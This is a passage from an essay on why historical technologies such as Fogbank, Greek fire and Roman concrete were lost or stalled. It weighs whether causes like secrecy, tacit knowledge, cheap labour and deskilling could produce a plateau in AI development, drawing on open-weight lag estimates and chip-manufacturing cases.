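GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Only $22 million of this went to solving the production problems. Another $23 million paid for developing a substitute after all, and $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay. Some accounts give a total of $92 million, but they count the substitute twice.

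GAO blames much of the warhead's delay on poor management, noting that the plant opened late by almost exactly the same amount of time. A better-run programme would still have had to relearn the process, but might have met its deadline. The delay is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge had been lost.

Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American warheads, explained the technical problem in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The original product had depended on an impurity that no record mentioned, because nobody had realised it mattered. The new plant removed more of the impurity, which made the product worse. Once the team understood why, it could control the impurity.

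Better records would not have solved this problem, because the original workers didn't know the fact that mattered. They hadn't needed to know it as long as they kept working in the same way. The investigation gave the new team a wider epistemic base, in Mokyr's sense, than the people who invented the process had.

In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA says that it never lost the recipe and had the ordinary difficulties of building a new production line, which retirements made worse. GAO, however, found that the agency had lost knowledge of how to make the material. The two accounts conflict less if "the recipe" means only the written instructions, because the NNSA may have kept those and still been unable to make usable Fogbank from them.

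The dispute was also political. Supporters of new warhead designs had used the trouble with Fogbank to argue that the United States couldn't maintain its old warheads indefinitely. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* uses the Los Alamos article to argue the opposite, that existing programmes were good enough. The recovery of Fogbank supports critics of the new designs on that material, but one success doesn't show that every other old component would be as easy to replace.

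### Can people uninvent a weapon?

Five years before the W76 programme began, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons altogether. They said that designers depend on skills that exist only in people. If a generation retired without training successors, their country would have to reinvent much of what they knew, even if it still had the textbooks and drawings.

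MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprints the article and describes its evidence, including interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The pair also summarised their findings for the Independent in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Designers told the pair firmly that computer programs, some a million lines long, had not replaced human judgement. They may well have been right, but experts are not neutral about whether a computer could replace them.

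Attempts to copy the atomic bomb are better evidence. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

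Both countries had to produce the nuclear material as well as design the weapon, and the Soviet Union did so after a devastating war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but it means nobody can tell how much of the four years went into learning skills that Fuchs's documents didn't convey.

MacKenzie and Spinardi claim less than the word "uninvention" suggests. They thought the skills might vanish after a gap of about two generations. Even then, a country starting again would know that the weapon works and roughly how hard it is to build, and it could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power. They also couldn't rule out someone finding an easier way to make a crude weapon.

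Fogbank supports the argument that a process can become hard to repeat within a few years after people stop using it, but it doesn't show that recovering a process has to take as long as inventing it. The importance of the impurity also wasn't tacit knowledge in the usual sense, since no experienced worker could have taught it to a newcomer.

### Counting the people who know

Secrecy makes a technique more likely to be lost because fewer independent groups know it. Even so, the technique is lost only if production also stops. While production continues, each group trains newcomers, and another workshop can replace one that closes.

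Suppose production has stopped and n groups still know the technique. Each group has a chance p of disappearing within a generation. If they disappear independently, the chance that all of them do so is p^n. Now add a chance s that a single event, such as a conquest, removes every group at once. The chance of losing the technique becomes:

s + (1 − s) × p^n

With invented values of 20% for p and 5% for s, the results are:

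| Groups that know | Chance of loss if independent | Chance of loss with a shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

If the groups are independent, secrecy that cuts their number from five to one makes loss 625 times as likely. With the shared shock, the same cut makes loss only about five times as likely, because even five groups face a 5% chance of disappearing together.

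These are the chances once production has stopped. If there is only a one in four chance that it stops, the overall chance of loss for two groups falls from 8.8% to 2.2%. This is probably why Greek fire lasted so long. The 436 years from Kallinikos's arrival to 1108 are about 14 generations, and a 20% chance of loss in each would have given the weapon only a 4% chance of surviving them all. The true risk was probably much lower while the navy kept using it. (Greek fire is a flattering example, though, because a secret weapon that vanished after one generation would hardly be famous.)

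Secrecy can also increase s, because it tends to keep everyone who knows the process in one place, under one employer. The Byzantine makers all depended on the emperor. Mycenaean scribes had depended on their palaces in a similar way, though they kept no secret. When rivals guard similar knowledge from each other, as AI companies do, that knowledge is less exposed to a single employer's failure.

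A shared shock can be peaceful, as with Fogbank, where one decision closed the plant and left no reason to train new workers. People hired at about the same time also tend to retire together, so the formula for independent groups overstates the protection that a dozen experts of the same age provide.

### Why only one came back

Byzantium never recovered Greek fire, but the NNSA was making Fogbank successfully by June 2008, less than 20 years after the original production ended. The agency says the new material is at least as good as the old.

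Money was the most obvious difference. The United States could afford a new plant, an emergency programme and a substitute at the same time. Its engineers could examine old Fogbank, practise in the pilot plant and use chemistry and computer models that had improved since the 1980s. The Navy also still wanted the material.

The Byzantines who retook Constantinople in 1261 had far less money and no comparable science for working out a forgotten process. But there is no record that they tried to recover Greek fire. In 1285 the emperor Andronikos II disbanded most of the fleet to save money, and in the next century gunpowder gave every navy in the region another way to burn and sink ships.

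## What the cases share and whether they apply to modern technology

American engineers recovered the Fogbank process in less than 20 years, while mechanics took about 1,400 years to match the gearing of the Antikythera mechanism. In some cases people stopped improving a technique, in others they stopped using it, and in others they forgot it.

| Case | What ended | Best-supported cause | Time until recovery | Evidence |
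|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek planetary gearing | Unknown | Small luxury market, rough gear teeth | About 1,400 years | Weak: one wreck |
| Hero's steam ball | Nothing, as it never improved | Cost more to run than a worker | Over 1,600 years to a practical engine | Good on cost |
| Linear B | Knowledge | The palaces that used it burned | Never back in use, deciphered in 1952 | Strong on the loss |
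| Wheel-made pottery in Britain | Use | Too few customers within reach | 250 to 400 years | Strong on the loss, fair on the cause |
| Roman concrete | Use, and some building-site habits | Nobody paid for vaults and harbours | Over 1,000 years | Good |
| Tasmanian bone points | Use, perhaps knowledge | Unknown, possibly isolation | None before Europeans came | Strong on the loss, weak on the cause |
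| Su Song's clock | Knowledge | One patron, gaps in the book | About 900 years, as a replica | Good |
| Chinese farm tools | Improvement | Easy improvements ran out | Centuries | Fair |
| Zheng He's largest ships | Use, then knowledge | The court stopped paying | No known attempt | Good on the cause |
| Greek fire | Use, then knowledge | The fleet decayed | Never | Weak |
| Fogbank | Knowledge | Production stopped and staff left | Under 20 years | Strong: official audit |

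Six of the eleven techniques (Linear B, British pottery, Roman concrete, Zheng He's ships, Greek fire and Fogbank) fell out of use because the people who had paid for them stopped doing so. Institutional collapse is therefore the best supported of the four proposed causes, though "collapse" is often the wrong word, since neither Ming China in 1433 nor the United States in 1990 was collapsing. A technique is at risk when it has only a few customers or when all its customers depend on the same roads and coins.

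Passing knowledge on poorly, or keeping it within a small group, mattered mainly after production had stopped, because people forgot quickly once they stopped practising. Su Song's clock is the clearest example of a technique that failed while someone still wanted it, but it was a single machine, and nobody had built one for 35 years. Slave labour has the least support as an explanation. It may have kept Romans from building more water-mills, but none of these techniques stopped because of it.

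*Technological Inertia in Economic History* proposes resistance as another cause, both from people whose assets a new technique would devalue and from intellectuals who oppose new technology on principle. The scholar-officials who disliked Zheng He's fleets fit this description loosely, though they objected more to the eunuchs and the expense than to the ships.

Chinese farm tools are the only case in the table with reasonable evidence of a plateau, the kind of stagnation that matters most for AI. Chinese farmers forgot nothing important and kept their customers, and the state survived. Lin's explanation is that craftsmen had used up the easy improvements, which is not among the four causes that writers on lost technology usually propose.

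### How rarely technologies disappear

In 2011 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, said on American radio that no technology had ever gone extinct worldwide. He meant that every kind of tool is still made new somewhere. NPR's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never?* (2011) describes the journalist Robert Krulwich's attempts to refute him. Krulwich found that people were still making carbon paper, parts for steam cars, Stone Age hammers and everything on six pages of farm tools in an 1895 catalogue.

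Krulwich then asked listeners for suggestions and picked three. Kelly describes his answers in *Technologies Don't Go Extinct*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He offered ordinary gangplanks as a match for the Roman corvus, a spiked bridge that crews dropped onto enemy ships. He matched radium suppositories with modern radioactive devices for treating the rectum, and the ferrite memory cores of early computers with ferrite cores that have other uses.

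Krulwich should not have conceded. A gangplank is not a corvus, and if categories are that broad, any flamethrower counts as Greek fire and almost no technology can go extinct. Kelly himself allows that the dispute may be "a game of semantics".

Kelly had also named four reversals as exceptions in The Technium's *Ratcheting Up Autonomy*: Greek fire, the Antikythera mechanism, a medical encyclopedia by the physician al-Razi whose Arabic text disappeared, and Japan's abandonment of guns for two centuries. The Japanese example is doubtful, because villagers kept matchlocks throughout that period to protect their crops.

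To explain why reversals are so rare, Kelly retells a parable by the economist Herbert Simon about two watchmakers. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever a customer telephones. If there is a 1% chance of a call at each part, the watchmaker who assembles each watch in one go needs about 2.3 million attempts at fitting a part to finish one. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into the watch. He needs about 1,200 attempts, because a call destroys only the unit he is working on.

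De Dondi's planetary clock fits the parable well, because simple gearing and the geometry of the planets had survived as separate units. But the parable is about how much an interruption destroys, and it doesn't explain why people start assembling the units again. In this case, they took more than a thousand years to start again.

The most careful survey is *Technically Lost* (2026) by Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance. It distinguishes between losing the objects, the recipe for them, the ability to produce them, any understanding of what they were for, and the knowledge that they existed. The Linear B tablets, for example, survived for three thousand years while nobody could read them.

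Maas also grades losses on a scale from −1 to 8. Grade −1 is for things that never existed, such as the heat ray with which Archimedes supposedly burned ships. Grades 1 and 2 cover obsolete devices that people could easily make again. Grade 3 covers technologies whose theory people still understand, but whose skills or factories would take a long time to rebuild. Grade 4 is for techniques that disappeared and came back. Greek fire is at 5, because its recipe is still unknown but later weapons have matched it. Grade 6 is for techniques that need an exhausted resource, 7 for genuine losses, and 8 for technologies that nobody remembers.

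The final list of genuine losses has one entry, the Electronium, an early electronic machine that composed music. The list is inconsistent, because it omits Maas's own example of grade 7, a method of petrifying corpses that the Italian Girolamo Segato invented in the early nineteenth century. It's also hard to see what the Electronium did that a modern computer can't. Either way, the number of permanent losses is tiny.

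Maas cites a similar argument by Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who built an online tree of historical technologies. Fortier-Dubois argues that few technologies flourished and then vanished for good, that many popular examples never vanished, and that the real losses were marginal. Calling them marginal relies on hindsight. Greek fire seems unimportant now that armies have better incendiaries, but it let a small Byzantine force beat a much larger fleet in 941.

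Temporary losses are more common, and they still happen. In 2013 NASA engineers had to redesign almost all of the F-1, the engine that launched the Apollo missions, although they had all the original drawings. Engineers in the 1960s had built each engine by hand, then tested and changed it until it worked, without fully understanding some of its behaviour. Many ordinary parts in the drawings were also no longer sold. Maas concludes that such losses are most likely when a process is secret, its makers worked by trial and error, it relies on tacit knowledge or unusual parts, and production stops for a while, all of which were true of Fogbank.

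### Rare extinction, common stagnation

Stagnation can be common even if the world almost never loses a technology for good. Suppose ten regions use a technique, and each has a 50% chance of giving it up within a century. On average, five will give it up. But if the regions are independent, the chance that all ten will is only about 0.1% (0.5^10).

Several of Maas's examples follow this pattern. Indus Valley cities had large-scale sanitation that nobody matched until the Romans, 2,500 years later. Wheeled carts disappeared from much of the Middle East for over a thousand years. Printers there cast tin plates from the ninth century to the fourteenth, but people then forgot the craft, and historians rediscovered it only recently. Kelly could count all of these as survivals, since people make drains, carts and printing plates today.

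Kelly's claim therefore gives little support to the expectation that AI will keep improving, because a ten-year plateau in AI would not involve losing anything.

But regional stagnation is also weaker evidence for an AI plateau than it appears. When British potters gave up the wheel, potters in Gaul kept using it, so Britain's experience is more like one company or country falling behind in AI than like the best models no longer improving.

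### Which cases people remember

Writers rarely discuss techniques that people invented, used and gradually improved. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 ancient techniques stalled, and that writers remember half of the stalled ones but only 1% of the rest. Their list will contain 25 stalled techniques and about 10 others, so stagnation will seem typical even though only one technique in twenty stalled. Adding more famous examples won't correct this bias, because it comes from choosing examples by fame.

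Decay biases the record in a less predictable direction. In *No True Scotland*, Maas describes what the historian Benjamin Breen calls the "wooden stupa effect". In the second century AD, the Kushan empire built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were reportedly 120 to 210 metres tall. Lightning burned them down, and so little is left that a visitor today would have no reason to suspect that the region's builders had outdone Rome.

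Missing evidence of this kind can hide both losses and continuity. A craft that worked only in wood or leather may have died out and left no trace that it existed. A craft may also have continued for centuries in materials that rotted, leaving a gap in the archaeological record. The long gap in the evidence between the Byzantine sundial-calendar and al-Biruni could reflect either a real break in the craft or work that didn't survive.

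Hindsight also affects what people count as progress. Historians pay attention to ancient gears and steam devices because later engineers built clocks and engines. Pacific islander navigators used stick charts to learn the pattern of ocean swells. These charts may have improved for generations without appearing in any history of progress, because they led to nothing used in modern factories. On this view, some societies described as stagnant were improving things that nobody now measures.

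The historian Ada Palmer, whom Maas quotes, goes further and denies that there were long periods of stagnation. Palmer argues that teachers make it seem as if little happened by hurrying through the centuries, whereas people in the 1320s were already nostalgic for the 1300s. This is a fair warning about school history, but people can feel that their world is changing even when their tools are not. Chinese life changed under the Ming, yet Lin's list has only four new farm tools for most of that dynasty.

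### Why Mokyr thinks the old limits have gone

Mokyr (2017) argues in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* that three obstacles held back premodern growth and that modern societies have removed them. First, population growth used up the gains from better technology, as Kremer also assumes. Second, trade made some regions rich, but their wealth attracted invaders and greedy rulers, who destroyed it. Third, inventors did not know why their techniques worked.

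This last point, about what Mokyr calls the epistemic base, is the most useful for AI because it explains how improvement can stop when nothing else goes wrong. *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic growth* (Mokyr, 2007) describes the world before 1750 as one of "iron-making without metallurgy". People could still invent by luck and persistence, but someone who knows why a device works can repair it and adapt it to new uses more easily, and knows which experiments to skip. If one variant in 1,000 works, an inventor who tries them in random order will need about 500 attempts to find it. A theory that correctly rules out 900 of them cuts this to about 50.

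Mokyr thinks that without such knowledge the industrial revolution would have stalled, and Europe would have kept its cotton mills and inefficient steam engines but improved them very little. The printing press and the three-masted ship had similarly settled into standard designs after the fifteenth century.

Water power offers a good test of Mokyr's theory, because the water-wheel existed before and after the science. Engineers in the West improved it only slowly for almost two thousand years. Progress suddenly accelerated in the eighteenth century, as engineers analysed wheels mathematically and ran better experiments. Some, such as John Smeaton, changed one component at a time. The timing fits the theory well. But demand was also rising, because factory owners wanted more power than millers ever did, and this could explain part of the acceleration.

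Textiles fit Mokyr's explanation less well. Mokyr himself says the new spinning machines needed very little science, and the historian Donald Cardwell wrote that nothing in them would have puzzled Archimedes. So a burst of invention doesn't require a wide epistemic base. Mokyr claims that a long burst does, which is harder to test because only one has lasted.

The epistemic base also includes more than formal theory. Henry Beighton published a table of steam engines' power in 1718, and engineers relied on such tables for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Reliable records of how a technology behaves can therefore support a good deal of improvement before anyone can explain that behavior.

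### Testing print and competition

Mokyr also argues that a society can hardly "unlearn" what it has printed and spread among many people. The best evidence is that the wars and revolutions after 1914 did terrible damage but did not lower the world's long-run growth rate. Germany after the Thirty Years' War and Rome after AD 200 recovered far less well.

The British navy's loss of the cure for scurvy shows the limits of this protection. James Lind showed in 1747 that citrus fruit cured scurvy, and by 1799 the navy was issuing lemon juice to its crews. In 1860 it switched to a substitute that didn't work, and doctors had to rediscover the cure in the early twentieth century, even though Britain had printing presses, learned societies and rival navies throughout. Nobody knew what in the lemons cured scurvy, so nobody could tell that the substitute contained too little of it. The case weakens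 the argument from print and strengthens the one from the epistemic base.

Printing is also better at preventing the loss of knowledge than at preventing stagnation. Chinese printers reissued Su Song's book, and Chinese farmers had printed manuals, but neither led to better clocks or ploughs.

Mokyr and others attribute China's slowdown to a lack of competition between states, and Reason's *Creative Forces* (1993) extends the argument to two other large closed empires, Russia and the Ottoman state. A VoxEU column objects that India and the Middle East were divided for much of their history, and Africa even more so, but none of them had an industrial revolution. Competition between states may help, but it clearly isn't enough to produce one.

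Competition between states can also do great harm, and Mokyr trusts it least of the three protections. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) calls it "a knife-edge problem", because rivalry between states led to both Sputnik and the First World War. The lecture is more pessimistic about politics than the 2017 paper, which held that small rich countries had little to fear from their neighbours. By 2025 Mokyr was warning of economic nationalism, populism and hostility to immigrant scientists.

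None of this rules out a plateau. Capital, trade and better institutions all bring smaller gains as a country accumulates more of them, according to the summary of the lecture in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026). Mokyr thinks knowledge may be different, because science makes possible inventions that were out of reach for earlier inventors. Better instruments lead to better science, which leads to better instruments. Experiments with vacuum pumps, for example, helped inventors build the steam engine.

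The history of instruments is good evidence that science and its instruments improve each other, but it doesn't show how quickly this happens. If each new instrument takes more resources to develop than the last, progress can slow even while the resulting discoveries keep getting better. Mokyr accepts in the 2017 paper that the question of diminishing returns will probably remain unresolved.

The biologist Jan Vijg has compared the industrialised West to late Rome and Qing China. Another VoxEU column responds that history is always a bad guide to the future. But if two thousand years of slow growth are no guide, it isn't clear why optimists should be able to rely on two hundred years of fast growth.

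### Whether to exclude premodern cases

*No True Scotland* argues against dismissing ancient and medieval examples in advance. Maas considers and rejects five ways of deciding which societies were technological enough to count: by familiar trappings such as stone monuments, by lasting art, by how well they treated people, by how well they survived, and by how much they contributed to the industrial revolution. Judging societies by survival, for example, builds in the bias that a historian should be trying to remove.

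The test based on the industrial revolution is the most serious, but Maas objects that historians disagree about what caused that revolution. If coal caused it, only mining and geography matter, but if the exchange of ideas did, printing matters most. Until historians agree, nobody can say which earlier societies were on the right path. Maas adds that slow change helps researchers, because the effects of one invention have time to appear before the next arrives.

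The evidence is against Maas's further claim that there was no sharp break between the premodern and modern worlds. The Nobel Prize organisation (2025) puts growth in many industrialised countries at almost 2% a year since the early nineteenth century. At 2%, incomes double in 35 years and grow about fiftyfold in two centuries. No premodern economy grew at anything like this rate for so long. The difference is large enough to matter even if each step towards it was gradual.

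Still, Mokyr and Maas disagree less than they seem to. Maas accepts that recent societies are usually more informative and says that the rule for including cases does not determine how much weight each one deserves. He also wants to know which paths technology could have taken, and a single strange example is enough for that, while a forecaster needs a fair sample to estimate how often progress stalls.

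### When a case is evidence

The weight of a case depends on how much likelier it is if AI will stall than if it won't. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

odds after = odds before × P(case | AI stalls) / P(case | AI does not stall)

The Roman potteries closed regardless of what happens to AI, so a case like theirs can affect the forecast only through a general rule that covers both, such as "technologies usually stall when they depend on a few customers". The case makes the rule more believable, and if the rule applies to AI, it makes a stall more likely.

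Suppose a forecaster thinks the rule has a 50% chance of being true, and that a case like the potteries has an 80% chance of occurring if the rule is true and 40% if it is false. Learning of the case raises the chance that the rule is true to 67%.

Suppose the cause named in the rule is present in AI. The forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of stalling if the rule is true and 10% if it is false, or 20% overall. Learning of the case raises the probability that the rule is true to 0.67, so the chance of a stall rises to 0.67 × 30% + 0.33 × 10%, or about 23%. If the cause is absent from AI, the chance of a stall is 20% whether or not the rule is true, so learning of the case does not change it.

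| Is the cause at work in AI? | Chance of a stall before | Chance after | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 20% | 23.3% | 1 to 3.3 |
| With 10% probability | 20% | 20.3% | 1 to 3.9 |
| Certainly not | 20% | 20% | 1 to 4 |

If a cause of past stagnation probably doesn't act on AI, it barely changes the odds of an AI plateau, however well historians have documented it. Even if a cause certainly acts on AI, and historians proved beyond doubt that it leads to stagnation, the forecast chance of a plateau would rise only to 30% (an invented figure). The rest depends on how strongly the cause acts on AI, and we can't learn that from ancient history.

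Selection weakens the evidence further, because writers with thousands of years of history to search would find some spectacular lost technologies whether stalls were common or rare. If the chance of finding one is 99% when the rule is true and 97% when it is false, the forecast rises only from 20% to 20.1%, even if the cause is certainly present in AI.

Lin's list of farm tools is less vulnerable to this problem because it isn't limited to those with dramatic stories. But historians chose to study China partly because it fell behind.

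## Do the same causes act on AI development?

The causes that ended older techniques matter to an AI forecast only if they also affect AI companies. They could slow the improvement of models, stop it for years, or make people lose the ability to build and run the models they already have. People are very unlikely to lose that ability, because so many of them hold copies of capable models. Cheap AI labour, secrecy and lost skills could slow progress, but a halt of several years would more plausibly come from a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips, or from an agreement between governments to stop development.

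### Would cheap AI labour weaken the incentive to improve?

Unlike Roman slave owners, AI companies pay extremely high prices for the labor they would like to automate. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people got offers on that scale. A system that does even part of such a researcher's job is worth a lot to an employer.

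The incentive to develop better models could fade later, once AI labour is cheap and few human tasks remain. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks a week that cost $100 each when a person does them, and an existing model does 60 of them for $2 each. A new model that only halves the cost of those 60 tasks saves the firm $60 a week. A new model that can take over ten more tasks, also at $2 each, saves $980. Cheap AI labour therefore removes most of the reward for making the same work cheaper, but little of the reward for automating more work.

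According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, many people still pay for the most intelligent model although open-weight ones are far cheaper, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Once an open-weight model can do a task, the cost of doing that task falls steeply.

Quick imitation could weaken the incentive to develop new models more than cheap labour could. As an invented example, suppose a new model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a free rival matches it. The developer makes a profit of $1 billion if its lead lasts four months, but loses $1 billion if it lasts two. Todd thinks fierce competition from open models probably holds prices below what the work is worth to customers.

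So far the leading AI companies have earned enough to keep going. By Todd's figures, OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Their combined growth rate can rise even if neither company speeds up. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their total grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of the total. Todd thinks the crucial question is whether Anthropic can stay near tenfold growth now that it is so large.

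Spending plans support the same conclusion. In February 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and the equipment inside them. Some of this pays for serving existing models to more customers rather than developing better ones. But companies are also using AI labour to do more research, which METR thinks probably explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Unlike Roman slaves, whose labour competed with the water-mill, AI systems doing this research help develop their own replacements.

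Abundant computing power may be a closer parallel to cheap slaves, since a company with plenty of chips has less reason to look for efficient methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that US export controls kept from buying Nvidia's best chips, put unusual effort into efficiency. It reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Companies with more chips might have found some of the same savings sooner if they had needed them. Such complacency could slow progress but seems unlikely to stop it, because a company that ran short of chips would start looking for the savings.

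### Secrecy and the three-month lag

AI companies publish much less about their methods than they used to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave major developers an average score of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, though the researchers also changed the questions between those years.

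Anthropic described its redactions in METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to know how fast AI is improving. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR couldn't be sure even with employee-like access, so someone who has only the published version has little chance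 of knowing. A secretive company's progress could slow down or speed up for months before the public noticed.

Secrecy is much less likely to cause a loss, because several companies know how to train models near the frontier and can rediscover each other's methods. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper on its training method. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had learned partly from the outputs of OpenAI's models, so the rediscovery may not have been fully independent. Even so, the secret lasted about four months, whereas Greek fire stayed secret for centuries.

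Open-weight models have followed the leading models since 2023, when Meta released Llama 2. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for each major open-weight model by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better score on an index of benchmarks to when the open model's weights became public.

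On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

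Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index of capabilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses another index from Artificial Analysis, which also produces the one Raschka uses. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months |
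| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | Leading open-weight models, recent releases | 2 to 3.5 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even by accident. Raschka also acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The true lag could therefore be well over three months.

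The lag behind the leading company also varies between releases. Yaroslavvb finds the widest gap, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest at DeepSeek's R1 a month later. The two use different tests, but one good release can clearly change the gap. Even with a ten-month lag, if the leading company vanished, others would probably match its public models within a year.

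A short lag between the leading companies and their followers protects less against a plateau than against the loss of a technology, because followers learn from the companies ahead of them. One way they learn is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The time followers take to catch up is therefore weak evidence of how fast they would advance with no one ahead of them.

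Downloaded weights also don't preserve all the knowledge that went into making a model. Anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3.1 Pro or adapt it to a special purpose, but nobody can tell from the weights how Moonshot chose the data or planned the training. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Interconnects suggests that closed companies might gain a further advantage by training directly on their users' feedback. To copy this, an imitator would need users as well as the method.

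When AI staff change companies, they take much of the unpublished knowledge with them. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and left for a new company, Thinking Machines Lab, in 2025. California courts refuse to enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, whereas a Byzantine maker of Greek fire had no rival employer nearby to join.

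Secrecy still wastes effort, since companies repeat each other's failed experiments. But it may also stop them from all settling on one approach too early, as the groups that shared everything did in Derex and Boyd's experiment. On balance, secrecy probably slows AI development a little, and it could slow it more if companies kept secrets better and fewer people changed jobs.

### What companies can copy and what they have to learn

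A computer can copy a model's weights and code exactly, so AI development avoids the copying errors that cause skills to be lost in Henrich's model of Tasmania. A company that fires all its researchers also still has its models, whereas a Mycenaean scribe could pass on Linear B only by training someone.

Training a new model at the largest scale requires skill that the files don't contain, partly because the equipment keeps failing. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta's engineers had already turned much of what was once tacit knowledge into software that found most faults and restarted the run, so staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

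OpenAI's experience was similar. In a discussion the company published in April 2025, its researcher Alex Paino estimated that five to ten people could now retrain a model like GPT-4. Building GPT-4.5, the newest large model at the time, had taken hundreds of people. The estimate assumed the small team would have OpenAI's current software and the lessons of GPT-4.5, so it doesn't show that outsiders could do the same. But it suggests that tacit knowledge matters most for the newest models, and that older ones get easier to rebuild.

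Chip manufacture depends much more heavily on tacit knowledge. Under Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy, engineers opening a new factory reproduce everything that might affect the chips, down to small details of pipes and equipment settings, because nobody can be sure which details matter. The original makers of Fogbank likewise did not know that its impurity mattered.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, had trouble transferring its skills to Arizona. It announced a factory there in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed this to 2025, blaming a shortage of people who could install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Local unions disputed the shortage. Production began in late 2024, and a company executive said the share of usable chips in early trials was slightly higher than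 at a comparable plant in Taiwan. The transfer worked, but it took more than four years, even with full help from people who already had the skills.

Transfer without that help is slower. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial chips, so hiring people who had done the work before seems to save years, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect.

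If today's chipmakers lost their skilled staff, AI progress would slow sharply but would not go back to zero, because Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, and the companies would still have drawings, machines and theory. Their situation would be closer to that of NASA's engineers studying the F-1 engine than to that of Greeks who could no longer read Linear B.

### Deskilling

AI could also weaken the skills of the people who build it. The best-known measurement of such an effect comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change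 in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment for Anthropic, published as *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to do tasks with a software library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things scored much better than people who let it write the code. The experiment shows that people can use AI in a way that teaches them little, but it covered only one short session, so it doesn't show how skilled they will be after years of using AI.

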